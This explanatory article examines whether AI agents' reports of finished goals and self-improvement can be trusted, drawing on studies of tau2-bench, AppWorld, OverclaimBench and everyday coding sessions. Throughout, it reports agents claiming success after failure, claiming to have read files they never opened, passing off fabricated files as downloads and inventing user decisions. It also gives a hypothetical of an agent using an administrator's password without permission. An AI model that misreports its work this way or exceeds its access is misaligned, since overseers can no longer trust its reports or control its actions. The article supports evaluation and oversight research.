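# Whether an AI agent's own reports of goals achieved and self-improvement can be trusted

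## What agents report about themselves and when a report is evidence

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It can edit files, run programs, search the web and send messages, and people now leave agents to work alone for hours or even weeks. People who hand over such long jobs rarely follow every step. They have to decide whether to accept the work from the agent's own account, such as a closing message, a list of completed goals and sometimes a tally of skills the agent has picked up. A long list of completed goals can also look like a sign that the agent is capable, or that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its users and developers intend.

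### An agent and the records it leaves

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that adds sales tax twice at checkout, and then to email her a summary. The model cannot access the shop's files directly. It writes a request to open a file, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and this continues until it writes a closing message reporting that the bug is fixed, the tests pass, and the summary has been sent.

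The transcript is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in that run. The end state is the condition of the shop's files and the owner's inbox after the agent stops. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

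A self-report is any statement or number about an agent's work that the agent wrote or computed itself. A completion claim is a self-report that a task or goal is finished, and an admission is a self-report that the agent failed, cut corners or broke an instruction. Completion claims can go wrong in two easily confused ways. A false success is a claim that the end state contradicts, even if the agent did everything it described. For example, an agent fixing a tax bug might run the tests, see them pass and report success, missing that gift cards are still taxed twice. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, such as writing that the tests passed without ever running them. It is still an overclaim if the fix works.

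*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a false report of success from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. A user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again only after the user objected, and found that its routine was discarding every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports they sampled.

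Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that the agent writes its plan and its final report but the harness logs the tool calls, so that log can be used to check both. Across 5,851 coding sessions, they found that reports referred to about one action in eleven. A summary should leave things out, but someone who reads only the report sees little of the run.

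Logs have limits too, because they can record an action without showing whether it worked. A log can show that the agent edited the checkout file, but not whether the edit fixed the bug. It can show that the agent called the email tool, but not whether the message reached the owner's inbox. Somebody has to measure the outcome directly, by placing a test order and reading the tax line, or by opening the inbox. Such a check is independent if the agent can neither write nor influence its content, data or result.

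An agent's transcript mixes tool results from the harness with the agent's own commentary, so some lines deserve more trust than others. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. In an example the paper constructs for teaching, an agent's log carries a valid cryptographic signature and lists three emails to outside addresses. The company's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, shows four. The signature authenticates the entries in the log but cannot show whether any were left out. The gateway's record doesn't establish that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person might have sent it from the same account.

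### Goals generated, goals achieved, self-improvements

Agents that run for days tend to produce three kinds of numbers. Goals generated is the count of goals the agent set for itself, excluding those a person gave it. Goals achieved is the count of goals marked as finished. Self-improvements is the count of things the agent records as progress in its own abilities, such as lessons learned, skills added, and changes to its own instructions or tools.

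All three appear in *200 Cycles*, a retrospective that an agent called Living Board wrote about its own 33 days of unsupervised work. A scheduler woke the agent, which read its notes from a database, did a task, recorded what happened and shut down until the next time. It reported completing 34 of its 47 goals (72%), some of which came from users and some from the agent itself. It had also stored 466 "learnings". The agent openly describes long idle stretches and blocked goals. It also says it completed more goals in one nine-day stretch than in all the other days combined, but its own figures contradict this, because it counts 15 for that stretch, which leaves 19 for the rest.

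With any such number it helps to ask who writes the entry, who decides what counts, and who can edit the record afterwards.

An agent's count of the goals it has generated can hardly be false, because writing down a goal is what makes it a goal. But the count can easily mean little, since an agent that splits one errand into five has generated five goals. *Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that generates its own goals and ran for 36 hours in a simulated web browser. During six hours when its simulated user was idle, the agent carried out 13 tasks, all of its own choosing, including refining its description of itself, tidying its memory and reading documentation. The count shows that the agent kept busy, but whether anyone benefited depends on what the tasks were.

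Agent systems differ in how they decide that a goal has been achieved. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the working model can mark its own goal complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says the model should do so only after comparing the objective with concrete evidence such as test results, and leaves pausing and clearing a goal to the user or the system. In Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, a second, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the goal's condition has been met, has not yet been met, or cannot be met. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this second model cannot run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the working agent has already brought into the conversation. In the *Sophia* experiment, a verifier built into the simulated browser returned a verdict of success or failure on each web task. A report of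 "goal achieved" could therefore be based on the working agent's own judgment, another model's reading of the transcript, or a check of the task itself.

Of an agent's reports about itself, claims of self-improvement usually have the least outside confirmation. When the agent in *Sophia* finished a goal it had framed as a skill upgrade, it added "OCR API proficiency" to its list of capabilities (OCR is software that reads text from images) and noted in that night's self-critique that it could now extract text from scanned PDFs. That may be true, but the entry is the agent's own description of its ability, and a count of such entries would rise by one whether or not the description was accurate. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page advertises an agent that writes its own skills, revises them as it works and "gets more capable the longer it runs". A growing folder of skills is consistent with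 that claim, but the skills could also make no difference. Finding out requires comparing the agent's work with and without them.

Whether an agent can edit the record is the easiest of these matters to overlook. ZenML, a software company that keeps a database of case studies, describes a harness in which one agent broke a project into more than 200 features and marked each as not yet passing. Later sessions worked through the list. The designers stored it in JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to alter or delete entries there than in an ordinary text file. This makes tampering less likely, but the agent can still edit the file. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which separate programs capture the agent's actions, and a verification process, rather than the agent, compares them with the agent's account and records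 the score.

### The likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves misleadingly. In its account, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before the speaker's word can justify a belief. Other philosophers reject this requirement, at least for people. For AI agents it is both reasonable and practical, because one can run an agent on many tasks, check the end states and count how often its reports were correct.

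What to count is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a completion claim,

likelihood ratio = (share of successes after which the agent claims success) ÷ (share of failures after which it claims success).

An agent's claim of success is evidence that it succeeded only if the agent is more likely to make that claim after succeeding than after failing. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The odds of success after reading the report equal the odds beforehand times this ratio, so a ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

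A hypothetical agent claims success after 98% of its successes and 50% of its failures, so its likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.50, or about 2. If it completes 600 of 1,000 tasks, it claims success on 588 of those 600 and on 200 of the 400 it fails, so about 75% of its 788 claims are true. If the tasks are harder and it completes only 300 of 1,000, but still reports at the same rates, it makes 294 true claims and 350 false ones, so only about 46% of its claims are true. The table adds a second hypothetical agent, which claims success after every failure.

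| Tasks that succeed | Failures followed by a claim of success | Success rate the agent reports | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 79% | 75% |
| 30% | 50% | 64% | 46% |
| 60% | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| 30% | 100% | 99% | 30% |

In the last two rows, a claim of success carries almost no information. A reader who already knew that 60% of such tasks succeed learns nothing from the report, and a reader who knew nothing about the tasks sees a reported success rate of 99% in both cases. In the upper rows, the true success rate halves from 60% to 30%, but the reported rate falls only from 79% to 64%, so someone comparing two agents, or one agent in two different months, would mistake a large difference for a modest one.

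An agent's reports of failure can be trustworthy even when its claims of success are doubtful. Suppose the first agent reports a failure whenever it does not claim success. It then reports failure after 50% of its failures and 2% of its successes, so such a report is 25 times as likely after a failure as after a success. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, about 94% of its reported failures are real. A single figure for the agent's "honesty" would hide the difference in reliability between its reports of failure and its claims of success.

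Zhao and colleagues prove a related all-or-nothing result. If two possible histories leave identical records but a claim is true in only one of them, no sound rule can settle the claim from those records. A report's length, detail and confident wording help only if they differ between the two histories.

An agent's record of honest reports in one setting is weak grounds for trusting it in another, because its likelihood ratio can change. In an experiment reported in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the experimenters took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The step remained unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployed agents. With the invented figure of 98% for true successes, the likelihood ratio falls from about 16 to about 1.5. At a success rate of 60%, the share of success claims that are correct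 would fall from 96% to 70%.

### The argument for trusting the numbers

Anyone who moves from "the agent completed 34 goals" to "the agent is capable" or "the agent is aligned" relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The agent knows what happened.
2. The agent reports what it knows.
3. The thing it counts is the thing people wanted.
4. A high count implies capability or alignment.

The argument needs all of them, and each can fail while the others hold.

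"Knows" can simply mean here that the agent would answer correctly if asked. An agent may not know about a fault because the fault never appeared in its transcript. In an account of coding runs that lasted several hours, Anthropic describes an agent that worked alone to build a program for making video games. The editing screens looked much as expected, but in the game itself the characters appeared and did not respond to the controls. The cause was a broken connection deep in the code that nothing on the screen showed, so an agent would learn of the fault only if it tried to play the game.

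Agents can also leave what they know out of their reports. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, paused coding agents at checkpoints in 37 tasks and asked them about their own work. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, while a second model given only their routine reports could answer 52.0%. In one run, the agent had worked out that changing the password on certain user accounts could cause a server error on the person's other devices, but its reports did not convey the condition. Everything in such a report may be true, but the supervisor won't know to ask about what is missing.

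Even an agent that knows everything and reports everything may have counted the wrong thing. The shop's agent could stop the double charge by switching off sales tax altogether, but the shop would then owe the tax authority money. *200 Cycles* describes a milder case. About 4% of Living Board's goals fell into a class the agent labelled "Grind Without Resolution", in which it finished many tasks but did not achieve the goal. A count of finished tasks would have given that work full credit.

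A high count of finished goals doesn't by itself show that an agent is capable, because the count also depends on how easy the goals were and how many chances the agent had. Living Board finished 15 goals in nine days while its scheduler fired reliably. Over the next eleven days the scheduler mostly failed and the agent executed a single task, though its abilities had presumably not collapsed. The count is even weaker evidence of alignment, since a list of finished goals doesn't record what the agent did along the way. The shop's agent might fix the tax correctly and send an accurate summary, but have used an administrator's password without permission to make the fix.

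An independent check makes the first two premises unnecessary. A test order at the checkout shows the same tax line regardless of what the agent knew or wrote. The check does not establish the other two premises. Somebody still has to decide what the test order should measure and what a correct tax line implies about the agent that repaired the shop.

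## Goals achieved: completion claims compared with what happened

Completion claims are the easiest self-reports to check, because someone can inspect the database, the files or the web page after the agent stops. In 2025 and 2026 several research groups did so across thousands of runs, and published rates of wrong reports ranging from 3% to more than 95%. Much of that spread exists because the groups counted different kinds of wrong report and divided by different totals.

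### Telling the kinds apart

False successes show up against the end state and overclaims against the transcript, but some reports need other labels. An omission leaves out a gap that the reader would want to know about, without stating anything false. A hallucination is an invented statement about the outside world or about material the user supplied. An honest failure is a failed task that the agent admits it failed. The online shop's agent could produce any of them:

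| What the agent did | What it reported | Kind of report |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug but never ran the tests | "Fixed, and the tests pass" | Overclaim |
| Ran the tests but missed the gift cards | "Fixed, and the tests pass" | False success |
| Fixed nothing and ran no tests | "Fixed, and the tests pass" | Both |
| Checked half the files it had to check | "I found two problems" | Omission |
| Could not fix the bug | "Tax is still charged twice" | Honest failure |
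| Fixed the bug | "Fixed; your state's rate is 7%" (it is 6%) | Hallucination |

In real use, an agent can do good work but describe it falsely. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research lab Transluce, describes an agent that added a link to a user's dashboard and deployed the code. The agent then requested the dashboard page, but the site redirected it to a sign-in screen. Its summary still listed the link under "Verified working". The link was probably there, since the deployment had succeeded, but the agent had never seen it. Transluce counts this as a mild, borderline case of overselling.

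An agent can describe incomplete work accurately. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked Claude Opus 5 to vet 240 mathematical proofs. In one run, the agent reported that it had read 74 of them line by line and identified 113 unread proofs as the main gap. It missed one of three planted errors, but whoever received the review knew that most of the proofs still needed to be read.

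A report can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. In another run by Smyth and colleagues, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra reviewed a payments program before release and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had done so, but compiling a file does not show the model its contents, and the agent had opened only 136 of the modules. Smyth and colleagues classify the report as an omission.

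Checking the end state is sometimes not enough to verify a completion claim. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked agents to download documents but gave them no download tool. Some agents wrote the document themselves, saved it under the requested name and reported a successful download. A check that only looked for the file would pass, so a reviewer would need the transcript to see that no download happened.

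A transcript can look just as innocent when an agent reports a false success without overclaiming. *An agent's account of its own work*, a lone researcher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a browser agent whose task was to log in to a website. The agent logged in, noticed the Logout link, clicked it, and then reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." It invented no steps and read the page correctly, but clicking the link had logged it out.

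None of these labels requires a finding about intent. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but they define it as a final report that looks more successful than the run was. In slides for the 2026 ICML conference, they argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word because the transcripts often show the agent recognizing the obstacle before it makes something up. For example, a log might contain the line "Extracted value: None", followed by an answer with a specific figure.

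### How often a failure ends in a claim of success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success in two public collections of agent runs. In the first, tau2-bench, agents built on eight models served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Software checked whether each run left the system in the state the task required. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed.

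Advani sorted the failures by their closing messages, counting phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" as claims of success, and phrases such as "I cannot", or a transfer to a human, as honest failure. This gave 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, plus 361 messages that fit both categories or neither. Hand labels for 200 of the sorted failures agreed with the original labels in 91.5% of cases.

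False successes made up 45% to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, even though the latter is trained to reason at length before answering. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the requested change should have gone through, without checking whether it had.

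The second collection, AppWorld, consists of errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. An agent that finishes writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret its prose, and separate tests check the state of the apps. The public results came from four older models, including GPT-4o, and four agent designs. Under two of those designs, all 2,602 status reports were "success". Advani excluded these, along with runs that ended without a status, and kept the 1,879 failed runs in which an agent had assessed itself. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

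In Advani's counts, agents under the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times and were right 589 times, or 29%. They were right all 454 times they wrote "fail".

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act and can see whether a repair worked, while in the airline and shop tasks only the agent can change anything. Advani suggests that the customer's independent check reduces false success in telecom, but treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. The labels may also contribute to the difference between domains, since any failure that ends in a transfer to a human counts as honest and some domains may produce more transfers.

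The pattern is similar in AppWorld, where false successes made up 65.2% of failures on tasks in the simulated Amazon store and 94.5% on Spotify tasks. Placing an order requires a change that either happens or does not, whereas music tasks involve a lot of reading, and an agent can look through a library, change nothing and still plausibly claim to have finished. The share was also higher on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%).

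In the browser experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b each attempted four small web tasks 20 times. A hidden check of the page, fixed beforehand, determined whether each run succeeded. The agent failed but reported success in 91 of the 160 runs. Another five runs ran out of steps, and no agent reported a failure in any of the 160. Both models logged in correctly every time, but on a counting task they failed in 38 of 40 runs without saying so. When the researcher then cut off the login session midway, so that the login page came back, Mistral Small admitted the failure in 18 of 20 runs.

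This is a small test by one person, and its rates are unstable. A third model's rate of false success reports on the login task ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions with the same code and prompt. Still, as in the telecom and Amazon results, agents seem more likely to report failures that are hard to miss.

Even when a failure is obvious, an agent may not report it. Guo and colleagues built 200 tasks around deliberate obstacles and tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier. In the simplest type, the agent had to answer a question from an attached file, but none of its file-reading tools worked. The agents answered without mentioning the problem in an average of 62.5% of runs, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the file opened but lacked the necessary information, the average was 76.4%. In a third type, there was a readable decoy file alongside the unreadable one,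 and the agents used the decoy without disclosing it in 53.6% of runs.

The remaining tasks asked for a download that could not succeed, followed by some analysis. Agents did not disclose the failed download in 72.1% of runs when the tool was missing and in 60.7% when the document did not exist online. When the document did not exist, they passed off a made-up file as the real one in 45.0% of runs. GPT-5 did this in none of its runs. It often wrote a substitute file, but it consistently stated that the contents were synthetic, which the researchers accepted as honest.

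The instructions are part of the explanation. Many of the file-reading tasks demanded a fixed format, such as a choice among listed options, which left little room to admit failure. When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three models, the rates of unreported failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95.0% to 72.5%, and from 87.5% to 52.5%. Telling the same models not to guess, and to report anything unusual, brought their rates down to between 25% and 50%. The researchers later added a dedicated tool for reporting failure. With it, the rate of unreported failure fell from 92.5% to 25.0% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

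### Why LLM judges missed the failures

If an agent doesn't flag its own failure, a second model could read the transcript and flag it. Advani tested this with five LLM judges on a sample of tau2-bench runs, asking each judge whether the agent had completed the task and how confident the judge was. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

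Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, 0.64, when it read transcripts with the agent's closing message removed. Neither a checklist of five criteria nor an instruction to go through the run turn by turn helped. Even when Advani supplied the task specification, with the list of actions a correct agent would take, Sonnet scored 0.632.

The judges based their ratings on the agents' wording. Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. The task failed in both cases, but every judge tended to rate the false successes as more complete. An agent that wrote that a refund "has been processed" got a higher rating than one that admitted it could not issue the refund. Anyone who used such a judge to choose between two equally capable agents would tend to pick the less honest one.

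Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, where judges saw only a list of the agent's requests to the apps and the top score was 0.537. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges were asked whether the agent completed its task but scored on telling false successes from honest failures. The correct answer is no in both cases, so a perfect judge would also have scored about 0.5.

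Much simpler classifiers did better than the judges on tau2-bench. Advani trained them on the words and word pairs in the agents' messages, and they scored an AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tasks. Advani reports that when 10% of runs could be flagged for human review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison overstates the classifier's advantage, because the published precision figures imply that nearly half of the judge's sample were false successes, so flagging a tenth of it could have caught about 22% at most. The difference in AUROC is not affected by this limit.

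Half of the classifier's flags at that setting were false alarms, and its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail, or the reverse. It learns how false successes are worded in one line of business. Newer judges may do better than these five, which all date from 2025 or earlier, but a judge that reads only a transcript still cannot check the database.

### Claims to have done all the work

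The tasks in Guo's experiment were impossible as set. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks, to learn what agents report about long work that they could finish. The agents had to examine a billing service, a cloud configuration, a payments program, a collection of proofs and a software team's backlog, each with 100 to 519 files. The researchers hid 15 defects in the material. In their prompts, they applied no pressure and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

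Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and the researchers confirmed that these models could take in the text of all the files for a task at once.

A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In those incomplete runs, the agent claimed full coverage 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

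| Model | Runs with unread files | Of these: claimed full coverage | Left gap unmentioned | Admitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
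| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

An LLM judge sorted the reports here too, but its task was easier than that of Advani's judges because it only had to compare each report with a list of the files the agent had not read. When the researchers repeated each judgment eight times, the verdicts were unanimous in 91% of cases.

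Grok 4.6's results show why omissions need to be counted. It seldom claimed full coverage, but in two-thirds of its incomplete reviews a reader would not have learned that anything was missing. The three GPT-5.6 models together claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled the reader, by claim or by omission, in 93.6%. OpenAI released these models after it began rewarding admissions of failure in training.

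Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 42.0% for agents that left files unread without mentioning it and 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The unread files are clearly the cause, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% otherwise. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, so an honest report can accompany poor work. Many of those runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot, so the pooled rates partly reflect which task the agents were doing.

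Even when a claim of full coverage was true, about a third of the defects went unreported. Smyth and colleagues asked one model to sign off on a single faulty proof. When it approved the proof, it had restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The model had the file, but it described the proof it expected to find.

One remedy for unread files is to split the reading among subagents, which are other agents that the main agent starts and directs. In a separate experiment with six of the models and 1,200 runs, the researchers either required subagents or forbade them. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. These figures imply that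 misleading reports fell overall, from 46% to about 31% of all runs, but that a reader who got an incomplete review was less likely to be told it was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues report that they made the collections large and spread the evidence across connected files, partly because real projects look like that and partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. There were only five tasks, and the researchers warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

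### Ordinary coding sessions and developers' own tests

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of artificial tasks by using records of everyday use. It covers 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, from September 2024 to April 2026. The researchers used a language model to find episodes where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and kept 16,118 of them. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

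Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically the agent said that an upload, a test or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it had not. The percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions. That is about 3,600 episodes, or one for every six sessions on average, though some sessions contained several.

Over time, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but the share of episodes involving inaccurate reports grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reporting. The growth is a tentative finding because it is not statistically significant in either editor-based or command-line sessions alone.

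The measured rate of false reports depends on how bad a report must be to count. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37% for SWE-chat reports covers any false or unsupported claim. Transluce examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own internal use, and found severe overselling, meaning cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences, in 1.8%. In one such case, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent recorded a dozen specific product decisions as the user's own and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

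Developers also test for false reports before release and publish some results in system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for Claude 5 models report scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems seen in coding traffic. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives figures from the Fable 5 card for a test in which models summarize a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

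In OverclaimBench, the same model, Fable 5, claimed full coverage in 74% of its incomplete reviews. The two figures are compatible because a model could be very good at reporting visible failures and still be poor at keeping track of what it has not done. In Anthropic's test, the session that the model summarizes contains the failures, whereas in OverclaimBench no error message marks a file that the agent never opened.

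Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often complied with system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. This differs from an unprompted completion claim, but it matters to anyone whose agent follows instructions written by someone who benefits from good news.

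### Which way the samples err

Several of the highest rates cover only failed or incomplete runs. The table uses the published counts to combine such rates with how often agents succeeded. The last two columns are upper limits because they are calculated as if agents claimed success every time they succeeded.

| Setting | Failures followed by a claim of success | Claims of success that were true | Likelihood ratio |
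|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline and retail | 47% | 88% | 2.1 |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 3% | over 99% | 29 |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 76% | 29% | 1.3 |
| OverclaimBench, claims of full coverage | 53% | 47% | 1.9 |
| Browser test, four tasks | 95% | 41% | 1.1 |

Claims of success were fairly reliable in the airline and retail tasks, where 88% were true, even though nearly half of the failed runs ended with one. In the AppWorld runs, only 29% were true. Most of this gap reflects how often the agents succeeded, since they completed 78% of the airline and retail tasks but 24% of the AppWorld tasks. In both settings, knowing that an agent had claimed success added little to what the completion rate already showed. Telecom was the only setting where a claim of success did much to distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

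The choice of tasks raises the rates in some studies. Guo and colleagues used tasks that nobody could complete as asked, so their experiment shows how agents report obstacles but doesn't measure how many completion claims are true in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues picked material that brought out the behavior. The AppWorld runs and most of Guo's models are old by late-2026 standards, and Anthropic's figures suggest that at least one kind of false summary has since become much rarer.

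Other features of the studies lower the measured rates. Tang and colleagues could count a false report only if the developer noticed it and complained in the chat, so they missed every false report that deceived the developer. OverclaimBench counted a whole file as read if the agent had read one line of it. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent read at least one line of every file, it had read less than half of the lines. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in normal use.

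Most of these experiments also left out the pressure that real users apply. *DecepEval* (2026) compared neutral instructions with instructions that pushed the agent to report success, and agents misreported more often under pressure in all three types of task. In one case, the instructions warned that an honest report about unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty. The agent understood the defect, but its report overstated how much work it had done.

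## Whether an agent can tell that it has failed

An agent can report honestly and still be wrong, because what it believes may be false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a referee who makes a wrong call. In one version, he could not have known the truth. In another, he is paranoid and believes in a bribe that doesn't exist. He is honest in both versions because he says what he believes.

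The agent that built a video game with unresponsive characters had no sign of the fault on its screen. Other agents have evidence of their failure but misread it. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed the branch to the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch in a contributor's copy of the project. The agent may simply have assumed that a successful push had updated the pull request.

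The cause of a false report matters to whoever has to fix the agent. Better feedback can correct an agent that misjudged its work, but it won't help if the agent had judged the work correctly and still reported it falsely. The cause makes no difference to someone deciding whether to accept the work.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success on each task. It is calibrated if, for example, it completes about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. It discriminates if it gives higher estimates to the tasks it completes than to those it fails. An agent can have either property without the other. In the table, two hypothetical agents each complete 30 of 100 tasks.

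| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate on each of the 30 completed tasks | 30% | 98% |
| Estimate on each of the 70 failed tasks | 30% | 91% |
| Average estimate | 30% | 93% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.63 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Researchers compute the calibration error by grouping estimates into bands, such as 90% to 100%, and measuring the gap between the average estimate and the actual success rate in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure.

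Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same estimates after success and failure, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Agent B is extremely overconfident but much more useful, because anyone who has checked it on a batch of tasks can treat every estimate below 95% as a sign that it failed.

An agent that reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails may only be recognizing hard tasks, rather than noticing its failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its chance of success at every step of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent could recognize which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara also trained models on recorded runs from three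 environments. In two of them, a formula that used only the step number and output length predicted success at least as well as the trained model's confidence.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks require changes across several files. A second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the work it saw the task and the existing code, during the work it saw the run so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch (the set of code changes). It could read files but not run the tests. The table gives the average estimates.

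| Model | Tasks completed | Before | A quarter through | Three quarters through | After | After, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Nearly all the averages are far too high. Surprisingly, seeing the finished patch seemed to make the models worse at telling successes from failures. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. None of these drops is statistically significant, and 22 to 35 successes per model are too few to measure them precisely.

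Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the model reviewing it estimate a higher chance of success. One task involved a new dark-mode setting for a web browser. Before the work, the model's estimate was 45%, with a warning that the agent might not have the exact name of an internal option. After the model reviewed the patch, its estimate rose to 82%, with the comment that the "logic seems sound", but the patch failed.

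The finding concerns only discrimination. Between the estimates made before the work and those made after it, calibration error rose from 0.35 to 0.42 for GPT, fell from 0.77 to 0.66 for Gemini and stayed about the same for Claude.

Falling confidence during the work was no better as a warning of failure. Claude's estimates of its chance of success fell in 97% of its runs, and they fell slightly more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). Comparing predictions across models didn't help either. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

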